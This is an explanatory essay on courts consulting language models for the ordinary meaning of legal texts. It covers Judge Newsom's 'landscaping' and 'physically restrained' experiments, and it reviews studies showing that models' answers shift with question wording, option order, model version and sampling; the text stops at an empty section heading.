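# Language models' default readings in ordinary-meaning and legal interpretation

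## Ordinary meaning and how a language model is asked about it

Ordinary meaning is what a legal text would convey to an ordinary speaker rather than a specialist. American courts give it great weight when they read statutes, contracts and insurance policies. Since 2024, a few judges have consulted large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, when interpreting legal texts. The best-known is Judge Kevin Newsom (2024) of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, who asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who support the practice, call it "generative interpretation". Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein adopt the term in their law review article *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), but argue that the models are not yet fit for the practice.

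A word's ordinary meaning can differ from its specialist meaning. Botanists class the tomato as a fruit, but in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) the US Supreme Court followed common language and classed it as a vegetable under the tariff.

Textualists are judges who hold that a law should be applied as people understood its words when it passed. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, gives their reasons for preferring the common reading. People should be able to find out what a rule demands of them by reading it, and judges who have to follow common usage have less room for their own policy views. Insurance adds a more specific reason, because the insurer writes the policy and the customer has to accept its terms. Colorado's courts therefore read a policy as a person of ordinary intelligence would and resolve ambiguities in the policyholder's favour, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary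 Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026).

Under that last rule, much depends on whether a text is ambiguous, meaning that it can reasonably bear more than one reading. A court applies a policy term's ordinary meaning if it has only one, but if it has two, a Colorado policyholder wins. With a statute, a textualist can look at legislative history only if the text is ambiguous. Yet judges share no threshold for ambiguity; Scher cites Justice Elena Kagan's remark that some people find a text clear where others still see plenty of question marks. So a tool that returns one meaning where speakers are divided can pick the wrong one, and it can also hide the disagreement and keep a court from applying the rule that should have decided the case.

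The standard example, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a sign reading "no vehicles in the park". Everyone would agree that a family car on the lawn breaks the rule, but competent English speakers can disagree about a bicycle or a child's toy car. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Litigation tends to concern the penumbra, because people rarely go to court over clear cases. A method of finding ordinary meaning therefore has to work on debatable cases, and its accuracy on clear ones is little evidence of how well it will do so.

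### The older tools

To decide what a word ordinarily means, judges first rely on their own intuition as speakers of the language. But each judge is only one speaker, has an unusual education, and already knows which party a given reading would help.

Dictionaries define words one at a time, but disputes often depend on the meaning of a phrase. Judges also have many dictionaries to choose from and seldom explain their choice, so they can be accused of shopping for a definition even though dictionaries look neutral. Scher adds that a dictionary from the year a statute was enacted may not accurately reflect that year's usage, since compilers often borrowed from earlier editions.

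Other scholars and judges have turned to corpus linguistics, the study of large text collections, to see which words appear near the disputed one. This method is known to miss some similarities in meaning. "Pilot" and "driver", for example, are close in meaning but tend to appear near different words. Someone also has to choose which texts to include.

The most direct way to find a word's ordinary meaning is to survey people. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested at a Supreme Court argument that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English (quoted in Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025, *Prompting from the bench*). Courts rarely do this. Surveys take time and money, respondents may not represent the public, and the order of the options can affect the result. A free program that had absorbed everyone's usage would be a very attractive alternative.

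### Snell, Deleon and Ross

James Snell installed a ground-level trampoline in a back yard, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, he sought coverage under an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" but did not define it. The trial court consulted dictionaries and held that the job was not landscaping. The appeals court did not have to decide whether it was, because Snell had said in his insurance application that he did no recreational or playground work, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. Judge Newsom agreed with that result and wrote separately about the hours he had already spent on the meaning of "landscaping."

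One dictionary definition Newsom consulted was based on plant cover, which would leave out walkways and accent lights. Another was based on appearance, which would leave out regrading a yard to keep water from the basement, a job he had once done himself and thought of as landscaping. He looked at photographs of the trampoline and felt that it was not landscaping, but he could not say why, and he distrusted the feeling. His clerk then asked ChatGPT, on what Newsom calls a lark, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer addressed both problems with the dictionary definitions, because it described altering the visible features of outdoor land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and listed paths, fences and water features along with the plants.

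They then asked the question in dispute, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", which is well inside the term's penumbra. ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini, gave a similar general definition of landscaping, but on the trampoline it offered a broad definition that would include the job and a narrow one that would not, and said the answer was a matter of opinion. Newsom summed up both responses as indicating that the work "just might be landscaping", which describes Bard's answer better than ChatGPT's. Newsom's opinion gives no version number for either model.

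He takes the answers seriously because the ordinary-meaning rule depends on common speech, and language models learn from an enormous sample of it. He cites a figure of 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the period, and describes material ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. Training teaches a model which words tend to go together, so he reasons that its output should statistically predict how people use a word, and that the people who wrote the text had no lawsuit in mind. He also thinks the models are inexpensive, good with context, and no more opaque than a dictionary, provided that the judge publishes the questions and the answers.

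Newsom conceded that models invent facts, that people with little internet access leave less text behind, and that a lawyer could try several models or phrasings and report the one that helped. His argument depends most on the inference that a model's answer reflects ordinary usage because its training text is broad, and this inference has also drawn the most criticism. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that a model asked about a word mostly reproduces what people have written about words. The *Snell* opinion offers slight evidence of this, since both chatbots' definitions closely resemble a Wikipedia sentence that Snell's own brief had quoted.

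On reflection, Newsom decided that the general question was the right one to ask and that the trampoline question was perhaps a mistake. He still held this view at a panel in September 2025, where, according to Harvard Law School, he said judges should not ask a chatbot to answer the question they have to decide.

Judge Newsom kept to the general form of the question in his second experiment, in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). According to Judge Rosenbaum's concurrence in the case, Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a shop cashier across a counter, took the money and left, all within about a minute and without touching him. Federal sentencing guidelines add two levels to a robbery's seriousness score if anyone "was physically restrained". Earlier Eleventh Circuit decisions applied this wherever a robber left the victim no choice but to comply, so the court had to affirm the increase. Rosenbaum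 thought those decisions were wrong on the plain text, and Newsom agreed with her. Other appeals courts were divided. By Rosenbaum's count, four read the phrase broadly, as the Eleventh Circuit did, while several others required more than a pointed gun and an order.

Newsom knew of no dictionary that defines the whole phrase "physically restrained". Rosenbaum had looked up each word and combined the definitions. In August 2024, Newsom asked the free versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each, in a new chat each time. Although the wording varied, he found a "common core" in all thirty answers: tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. That fits his and Rosenbaum's reading of the guideline, though a few of Claude's answers also listed blocking a person's path, which need not involve touch. Newsom used the definition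 to decide for himself whether a person held at gunpoint is physically restrained, rather than asking the models.

The variation alarmed him at first, but he came to see it as a merit, reasoning that a street survey would also produce answers that were worded differently but similar in meaning. However, ten chats with Claude 3.5 Sonnet are ten draws from one model, not answers from ten speakers, so their agreement shows how consistent the model is more than how widely people share its reading. Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined the proponents' experiments, including *Snell*, and call the results brittle and often arbitrary.

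The third episode concerns common knowledge rather than the meaning of a word. In *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed Niya Ross's conviction for animal cruelty. She had left her dog in a parked car for over an hour on a 98-degree day with the windows a few inches open. The prosecution had offered no proof of the temperature inside the car, and the majority, in an opinion by Judge Shanker, held that common knowledge could not substitute for that proof. Judge Deahl dissented. To check his own sense of what everyone knows, he asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions is harmful, and it answered with an unqualified yes. He then tried the facts of an older case in which the court had found the evidence insufficient, where a German shepherd was left outdoors for five hours at 25 degrees, and the answer amounted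 to "it depends". Both answers fit the outcomes he thought right.

The majority replied with its own experiment, based on an earlier case in which the court had refused to assume that a running ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car would have sold for $3,000 to $5,000, which suggested that a confident answer from ChatGPT doesn't establish what a court may take as proved. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth over $1,000 *beyond a reasonable doubt*, and ChatGPT answered that it depended on mileage and condition. Each side had found a phrasing that supported it. Both doubted that ChatGPT is a good proxy for common knowledge, and Deahl pointed out that it can also name the forty-first element, which most people can't. Judge Howard, concurring, approved of how both colleagues had used the tool because neither had let it make the decision.

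Judges' reactions since then have been mixed. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, commented on a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI as an adjunct in a Texas election-law case. The court wrote that the public must not come to think that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. By contrast, according to Colorado Lawyer, Newsom and his chief clerk, Alana Frederick, still think models can help with a text's ordinary *understanding*, which includes the unspoken context people bring to it. Their 2026 article distinguishes this from the text's ordinary meaning. If the goal is to find that understanding, asking a model only for a definition leaves out most of what matters.

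### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training.

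The prompt is the text the model receives. It includes the user's question, any earlier exchanges in the same chat, and often instructions from the company running the service. When Newsom repeated a question to Claude in the same conversation, the first answer was part of the input to the second. He opened a new chat for each of his thirty later queries to avoid this.

The picking usually involves chance. Suppose that after the trampoline question a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 as the first word of the answer and "no" 0.3 (invented figures). Software that draws at random in those proportions will open with "yes" in about seven chats out of ten. A setting called temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the odds. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

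p′(yes) = p(yes)^(1/T) / [p(yes)^(1/T) + p(no)^(1/T)]

At T = 1, the chance of "yes" stays at 0.7. At T = 0.5, it rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. As T approaches zero, it approaches 1. A judge who sees ten identical answers at temperature zero can therefore tell which reading was more probable, but not by how much.

Researchers can sometimes read the token probability directly instead of sampling answers. Purushothama and colleagues do this with short insurance stories. In one, a policy covers "car accessories" and an accident damages a satellite navigation unit. The prompt asks whether ordinary speakers would consider the owner covered, yes or no, and ends with the words "Final answer is:". They then compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. This removes sampling noise, but a probability of 0.7 on "yes" describes only the model's next word. Researchers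 would still have to ask people to find out whether 70 per cent of them would also say yes.

Developers typically train a chat model in three stages. In the first, text prediction, the model predicts the next token in many passages, and a procedure adjusts its weights to reduce each error. A model trained only this way is called a base model. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on instructions paired with good responses so that it learns to answer. In the third, preference tuning, human or automated raters judge the model's responses, and training shifts the weights towards producing the kind they prefer. Newsom's argument from everyday text concerns the first stage, but the chatbots he consulted had also been through the later two.

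A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so a user's question does not change them. To serve the public, companies run many instances, or copies, of a model at once, all with the same weights.

### Default readings and where they come from

A model's default reading is the one it gives when nobody has argued for any reading. ChatGPT's "yes" to the trampoline question is an example, since the prompt contained no policy, photographs or argument from either party. The default can differ from the dominant reading, which is the one most people give. It may also differ from some speakers' usage. In an example Newsom came across, ChatGPT offered only the sled when asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", although in the American South and Midland the word can also mean a knitted cap. The sled may well be the dominant reading across the country, but it could be the wrong one in a contract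 between two Tennessee clothing shops.

There are two ways to think about a default reading that appears quickly and without alternatives. The first is premature closure, a term from the study of human judgment for settling on a familiar answer before fully hearing the case. Newsom would have made this mistake with the photographs if he had stopped at his first impression. The second is a training-fixed prior, a leaning stored in the model's weights before it reads any case material.

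The question is whether a model's default reading is more like a judge who makes up their mind before weighing everything, or a starting point that training fixed and every copy shares, and how far argument can move it. The two can look the same in a transcript, but they call for different remedies. The judge might have decided differently had the papers arrived in another order, and a colleague might have kept an open mind. A prior in the weights is there whatever the order, and because every copy has it, a second chat doesn't provide an independent opinion, and a hundred courts consulting one model would all start with the same lean. Even so, the first good argument might be enough to change the model's reading. A model could also have both problems, starting with a fixed leaning and then giving too little weight to what it reads.

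## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. For example, a chatbot might answer that an insurance policy covers a loss when the question is worded one way, and that it doesn't when the same question is worded another way. The chatbot then has no settled reading of the policy, so there is no default reading to trace to its training or compare with a judge's hasty first impression.

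Purushothama and colleagues ran the largest test of how wording changes models' answers to ordinary-meaning questions, published in October 2025 and revised in May 2026. They asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, wording the question nine different ways, and compared the answers with those of more than 1,300 people.

### One dispute, nine questions

The disputes come from a 2023 study of how people read insurance contracts, by Brandon Waldon and others. Each pairs a clause modelled on a real policy with a short story about a loss, and the outcome depends on the meaning of a debatable expression such as "professional movers" or "wear and tear". In one dispute, Steve's satellite navigation unit was in the car during an accident and was damaged, and his policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)".

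The participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, read the clause and the story and chose "yes", "no" or "can't decide". About thirty people judged each dispute. The majority favoured the policyholder in 84 of the 138 disputes and the insurer in the other 54.

For the models, the researchers added a phrase asking how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed word, here "accessory". They then asked about coverage in one of nine ways:

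| Form | Question | Reply that means "covered" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| No/yes | Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Negation | Is Steve not covered, yes or no? | No |
| Agreement | Do you agree that "Steve is covered"? | Yes |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that "Steve is not covered"? | No |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that "Steve is covered"? | No |
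| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that "Steve is not covered"? | Yes |
| Options | A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A |
| Options flipped | A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B |

Anyone who thinks a navigation unit is an accessory should give the reply in the right-hand column every time. The models ran at temperature zero, so a difference between two forms of the question comes from the wording, not chance.

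Of the 15 models, seven were base models and seven were instruction-tuned. Most were from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the oldest was GPT-2, from 2019. Only GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) had gone through the full training of a commercial chatbot.

Across 15 models and 138 disputes, 2,061 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced both "covered" and "not covered" among the nine forms of the question. GPT-4 accounted for five of the nine unanimous pairs. A single differing answer was enough to break unanimity, but many of the shifts were large. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama favoured coverage in 47 per cent of the disputes on the agreement form, but in only 1 per cent when "not" was added to the statement.

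Several models' answers also barely changed with the story. On the plain yes/no form, six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 92 per cent of the disputes, and three of them gave it to all 138. Those three were the base and instruction-tuned versions of the smallest Llama, which always came out as "covered", and the instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion weights, which always came out as "not covered". Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to a stopped clock, because an answer that never changes can still be right some of the time.

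### Defaults of meaning and defaults of form

A model may always answer "yes" because of either of two defaults. With a default of meaning, it favors one reading of the text, so it counts a navigation unit as an accessory however the question is worded. With a default of form, it favors one kind of reply, such as "yes" or the first option on a list, whatever the question is about. A judge who asks one plain question can't tell which default produced the answer. A judge who asks all nine forms can, because in some forms "yes" means that the policy covers Steve, and in others it means that the policy doesn't.

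A model that always answers "yes" and always picks option A is counted as answering "covered" on five of the forms in the table and "not covered" on the other four. Always answering "no" reverses the split, and always picking option B instead of A changes neither result. A model with a firm reading of the policy and a good grasp of grammar gives the same coverage answer on all nine forms.

The smallest instruction-tuned Llama split five to four in 129 disputes and six to three in the remaining nine. A model that always repeated the same word would produce almost exactly this result, whereas coin tosses would split five to four only about half the time. So although the model answered "covered" in all 138 disputes on the plain form, it was very probably not interpreting anything.

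The 8-billion Llama answered in the insurer's favour every time on the plain form. A habit of saying "no" can't explain its results, because in 93 disputes it gave the same answer on at least seven forms. It may tend to refuse claims whatever the facts. That would be closer to a default reading, but it would still give a judge no evidence of what the disputed word means.

Both kinds of default can affect the same answer. As a simplification, the model's lean towards "covered" can be written as m + f, where m depends on the policy and the story, and f on the form of the question. The model answers "covered" whenever the sum is above zero. If f is large enough in either direction, the answer stays the same even when m changes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama fits this picture on the negative agreement form. It answered "not covered" almost every time, but its token probabilities still rose and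 fell weakly with the share of people who favoured coverage.

If this account is right, asking the question in two forms, one where "yes" means covered and one where "yes" means not covered, would partly correct for a pull towards "yes". The pull raises the sum in the first form and lowers it in the second, so averaging the two would cancel f and leave m. Survey researchers use much the same method to correct for respondents who tend to agree with any statement. The correction works only if the pull is about equally strong in both forms and the model has understood the negative.

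### How unstable was GPT-4?

GPT-4 matters most here because it is the only one of the 15 models that resembles the chatbots judges have used. It gave the same answer on all nine forms in five disputes, on eight forms in 63, and on seven in 57. Its answer therefore differed on at most two forms in 125 of the 138 disputes, which is much more consistent than the figure of 2,061 suggests.

Four forms of the question also produced 67 per cent of the answers that went against the same model's majority. Three of these forms contain "disagree" or a negated statement, and the fourth is the list with "covered" as option A. Across all the models, the disagreement form produced a minority answer in 1,256 of the 2,070 pairs, and the plain yes/no form in only 188.

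Disagreement with negation is hard for people too, as Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4's probabilities moved further on this form than on any other, with an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.56 from the plain form, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means completely different ones. The more people thought the policy covered a loss, the more GPT-4 tended to answer "not covered". It most likely failed to account for one of the two negatives. Somebody who thinks Steve is covered could easily make the same mistake without having changed their mind about the word "accessory".

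Excluding the four worst question forms, GPT-4 gave the same answer to all five remaining forms in 92 disputes, and to four of the five in another 41. One of those five, "Is Steve not covered?", is ambiguous in English, since "no" can mean either that he isn't covered or that he is. GPT-4 seems to have read most disputes fairly consistently but to have had real trouble with negative questions.

The trouble with negatives still matters in court because it could help a lawyer who tries several phrasings and reports the one that favors their side, a tactic Newsom foresaw and Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". A double negative would look odd in a brief, but a lawyer could ask whether a loss is "not covered" without raising suspicion. It would also help to know whether people were divided on the 13 disputes in which GPT-4 split five to four or six to three. If they were, such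 close splits would be a useful sign of ambiguity.

Consistency across wordings is also not enough to show that a model's answers match people's judgments. On the same five forms, the base version of the smallest Llama gave the same answer every time in 109 disputes, more than GPT-4 did, but its answers had almost no relation to what people thought.

The choice of models limits what the study can establish about chatbots. Base models have had no training in answering questions, so their replies to "do you disagree" may be a poor guide to how they would read a contract. The researchers had a reason to include so many, since models with little or no later training are the right ones for testing Judge Newsom's argument from the breadth of the training text. The results are strong evidence against the idea that text prediction alone is enough. They are weaker evidence against using a finished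 chatbot, because GPT-4 is the only one in the sample.

The method may also understate what the models could do. The researchers scored only the first token of each reply, so no model could work through the negatives before answering. When they checked 1,242 responses from the 70-billion-parameter base Llama model by hand, the first token matched the written answer in 97 per cent of them. Nobody tested the nine forms on the human participants, so we don't know how much people's answers would have changed.

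### The comparison with people

To compare a model with people, Purushothama and colleagues take the difference between its two probabilities, Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered), which runs from −1 to 1. If a model tracked opinion perfectly, the share of people choosing "covered" would equal 0.5Δ + 0.5. That gives everyone when Δ is 1, half of them when it is 0 and nobody when it is −1. The researchers then fit the best straight line to the 138 disputes and measure how much of the variation in people's answers the line accounts for:

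R² = 1 − Σ(hᵢ − ĥᵢ)² / Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²

Here hᵢ is the share of people who chose "covered" in dispute i, ĥᵢ is the share the line predicts from the model's Δ, and h̄ is the average share over all disputes. An R² of 0 means the model's answers predict these shares no better than the average does, and an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

The best fit was 0.60, for GPT-4 on the plain yes/no form. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52 on the same form, and no other model got above 0.27 on any form. GPT-4's fit was between 0.54 and 0.60 on six of the nine wordings, but it fell below 0.10 on the negation and disagreement forms and was 0.24 in the wrong direction on the double negative. This supports the view that GPT-4 read the disputes more consistently than it handled the questions.

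With the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", GPT-4's probabilities predict the human majority in 83 per cent of disputes, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". The 83 per cent is a favourable estimate because it comes from the best of nine forms of the question, and because the researchers chose the cut-off using the human answers, which a judge could not do. Even so, they regard an error in one case out of six as disqualifying. They also cite Martínez's survey on decided cases, in which GPT-4 scored the same 83 per cent wherever lay readers had a clear majority.

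Other features of the comparison make the model look worse than it is. With only thirty people per dispute, sampling error can easily move the human share by nine percentage points, so even a perfect model would have an R² below 1. And if people split 16 to 14, a model answer that matches the 14 counts as an error, even though it is hardly a misreading of English.

GPT-4's probabilities were also much more extreme than public opinion. The slope of its line is 0.26, about half of what perfect tracking would give. At the ends of the line, about 82 per cent of people would be expected to say the policy covered the loss when GPT-4 assigned all its probability to "covered", and about 30 per cent would still be expected to say so when it assigned all its probability to "not covered". A judge who took the model's near-certainty to mean that speakers were nearly unanimous would miss a large minority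 in both cases.

The worst mismatch reported involves a sculptor called Belinda. Her home policy covers "escape of water", which it defines as damage from a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. She fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint leaks through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17 per cent of people, about five in a group of thirty, thought the policy covered this. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, with a Δ of 0.85.

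The wording of the question may have contributed to GPT-4's answer, which looks like a plain mistake because paint isn't water. The prompt asked GPT-4 to consider "just how" ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is an internal source. The obstacle to Belinda's claim is the word "water", which the question did not mention. The human participants read the clause and the story and said whether the policy covered the claim, without being pointed to a particular phrase. GPT-4 may therefore have misread the policy, or it may have answered the narrower question too literally. Asking again without the phrase, or with "water" in its place, would help to show which. The same risk exists in any real case where the judge or a lawyer picks out the word for the model to consider.

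Only the people were allowed to answer "can't decide". A yes/no question makes a model choose one answer even when its probabilities for the two are nearly equal. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of large models, describes a 138-item insurance test from the LegalBench collection that avoids this problem by accepting "it's ambiguous" as a third answer. That is the correct answer for the items on which the crowd disagreed most. Under a rule like Colorado's for ambiguous policies, it could decide the case.

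### Looser rewordings

The nine forms vary only the question, but real lawyers would also describe the facts differently. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested this kind of variation on five contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had used to argue for generative interpretation. As Purushothama and colleagues describe the study, Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute, including the question and the term in dispute. He then measured how the relative probability of the two answers changed across paraphrases. He found considerable prompt sensitivity across models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

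Two thousand versions show the whole spread of a model's answers to a dispute, which nine can't do, and they are closer to the variety of wording that a court would meet. But a paraphrase can change the meaning, and Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of Choi's change the wording substantially. If a paraphrase replaces the disputed term with a near-synonym, a different answer may be the right one, and some of the movement Choi measured would then reflect correct interpretation rather than instability. Their own forms avoid this problem, though some are in stilted English. Both studies found models changing their answers, which is stronger evidence because their designs have opposite faults. Still, five disputes are very few, and both studies concern contracts.

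Neither tests the kind of question that Judge Newsom settled on, which asks for a definition and so has no "yes" or "no" to favour. Waldon and others tested that kind, in work that Purushothama and colleagues also describe. They subtly edited Newsom's questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" to get the opposite judgment, and they succeeded. Because this was a deliberate search for failures on two examples, it shows that a motivated party could do the same, but not how often an innocent change of wording would have that effect.

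### Newer models

The models that Purushothama and colleagues tested date from 2019 to 2024. Many later models are "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This may help them work out what a question with a double negative means, so the form of a question should probably affect their answers less.

The one direct test on legal material supports this. Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on disputes based on the same set, with its reasoning on and off. They collected new answers from people and used fewer forms of the question. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but that its correlation with human judgment was still lacking.

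A model can therefore answer consistently across wordings without agreeing with people's readings, and consistency seems to have come sooner. A judge can catch a model that contradicts itself by asking the question in two different ways, but would need a survey to catch one that departs from common usage in the same way under every wording.

Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, similarly write that the leading platform models (those that companies run as a service) are less sensitive to the framing of the question than smaller models and agree with people to some extent, but can still give an implausible answer to a yes/no question. Schneider co-wrote both the 15-model study and the GPT-5 study, and this remark summarizes that work without adding to it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos think the models, if useful here at all, are probably useful for suggesting arguments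 for and against a reading, which the judge would then assess.

A more recent result, from outside law, suggests that reasoning reduces prompt sensitivity but does not eliminate it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of equivalent logic puzzles that were worded differently. The puzzles are chains of "front" and "behind" relations, so the two wordings certainly mean the same thing. At medium and high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps. At low effort, it gave matching answers to 78 per cent of the 1,024-step pairs. A separate test used chains twice as long and also changed the presentation. Even at high effort, GPT-5.4 solved 94 per cent of these puzzles in their original wording but only 65 per cent in the equivalent wording.

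An insurance clause and a story about a navigation unit take up a few sentences, and the failures at high effort came only with far longer material. On a question as short as Steve's, a current reasoning model should be much less likely than the models of 2024 to mishandle a "not". A judge asking about a long contract with many cross-references and exceptions would still have reason to ask the question in more than one way.

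## How the answer changes with the model, its version and chance

A judge can ask a question in the same words and still get different answers by using another company's model, by asking again after the company has replaced the model, or by asking the same model twice. A default reading therefore belongs to at most one version of one model, and even that version may give it only some of the time.

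In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) write that more sophisticated models "tend to converge on meaning", whereas dictionary definitions vary with people, place and time. They propose that courts give a language model the contract, and sometimes evidence from outside it, to estimate what the parties meant. Their main reason is cost, since few people can afford to litigate a contract and few courts can afford a survey. They do not want models to decide cases, and they accept that the methods for questioning models still need validation, but they call the approach "good enough for many cases".

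Arbel and Hoffman's evidence comes from well-known contract cases. In one, borrowers wanted to repay a $56 million loan early, although the note said they had no right to. Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all from 2023, to rate from 0 to 100 how well the note's language could support the borrowers' reading, and repeated the question many times. The average rating was about 41. GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave similar ratings, while Llama 2, the weakest of the three, rated the borrowers' reading higher, which fits the claim about convergence.

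In another of Arbel and Hoffman's cases, the two strongest models in the study disagreed. New York City had promised in 1924 to build and extend sewers for upstate communities, and the court held that this did not require it to enlarge an overloaded treatment plant. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured the opposite reading, based on a clause about future growth. Claude 2's answer treated the same clause as creating only a reasonable obligation and was closer to the court's. This was one of a handful of cases in the study, which Arbel and Hoffman describe as a "curated tour" of the method's greatest hits.

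### One prenuptial agreement, two OpenAI models

Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined these experiments because they considered them the most careful in the field. They began with the divorce of Jennie and Mark Famiglio. The couple's prenuptial agreement tied Jennie's payment to the number of full years they had been married when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". She filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. Seven years entitled her to $2.7 million and ten years to $4.2 million. A Florida appeals court held that the earlier filing counted.

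Arbel and Hoffman put the question to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Once the answer had reached "The", the token probabilities for the next word were 94.72 per cent for "second" and 0.68 per cent for "first", a ratio of about 139 to 1. OpenAI later withdrew that model, so Grimmelmann and colleagues used the replacement it recommended, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023. Under otherwise identical conditions, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second".

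The newer model happens to lean the same way as the court. But a judge who saw the earlier version's 94.72 per cent would probably have thought the matter settled, and the next version of the same product leaned the other way. Withdrawal is also a problem for Arbel and Hoffman's suggestion that parties could choose a model in their contract, because a prenuptial agreement may have to last for decades and OpenAI withdrew this model within two years of releasing it.

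The 94.72 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it is the chance that "second" comes next after one particular opening, and a model can open its answer in many ways. Grimmelmann and colleagues examined different openings for GPT-3.5 and found opposite leanings in two phrases that mean the same thing here. In "The ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second", while in "The date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first".

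The overall chance that the answer names the second filing is a sum over all the openings:

P(second) = Σ P(opening) × P(second | opening)

Suppose the model used only those two openings and always went on to name one of the filings. "Second" would have a probability of 1/3 after "The" and 5/6 after "The date of the". If the model used both openings equally often, 58 per cent of its answers would be "second". If it used "The" in three answers out of four, that share would drop to 46 per cent and "first" would become the more common answer. The model's apparent reading of the prenuptial agreement would have changed because of how often it used each opening.

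Arbel and Hoffman's figure is one term in that sum. They warned readers not to take the probabilities literally, since the model might go on to write that the first filing would *not* control. Sampling many complete answers would avoid both problems, because it estimates the whole sum and counts the conclusions of full answers.

### When models agree on option A

Arbel and Hoffman had suggested making the question multiple choice so that phrasing can't interfere. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried this on eight versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, listing the first filing as option A and then swapping the options. The table gives the probability of each letter. Some pairs add up to well under 100 per cent because the model often began its answer with something other than a letter.

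| Model | A = first filing | A = second filing | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | A 91%, B 2% | A 91%, B 1% | A both times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | A 0%, B 92% | A 47%, B 23% | Second filing both times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | A 8%, B 4% | A 14%, B 5% | A both times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | A 35%, B 26% | A 63%, B 3% | A both times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | A 89%, B 4% | A 91%, B 3% | A both times |
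| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | A 100%, B 0% | A 59%, B 41% | A both times |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | A 96%, B 1% | A 94%, B 5% | A both times |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | A 9%, B 90% | A 100%, B 0% | Second filing both times |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed on an answer with more than 90 per cent probability each because both were choosing the letter A, regardless of the contract. To a judge who asked them with the options in one order only, this would have looked like strong confirmation from two rival companies' models.

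The article puts the two exceptions in a footnote, but they deserve more attention. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, chose the second filing wherever it appeared on the list. This gives some support to the idea that better models respond more to the substance. But the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo also kept to the second filing, while later versions followed the letter, so a newer version is not always better. An opinion that reports only "ChatGPT" or "GPT-3.5" leaves out the exact version, which can change the result.

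GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o often declined to choose, and they seemed less sensitive to the order of the options than to the names. When Jennie filed and Mark paid, GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing 18 per cent of the time. When the names were swapped, it did so 49 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's rate rose from 24 to 47 per cent. The models may have learned a pattern about husbands and wives, or the real case may have been in their training data and made them less likely to choose immediately when the names matched. Neither would be a good reason to read the clause differently, but testing other names would help to show which explanation is right.

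### Ten models and two settings

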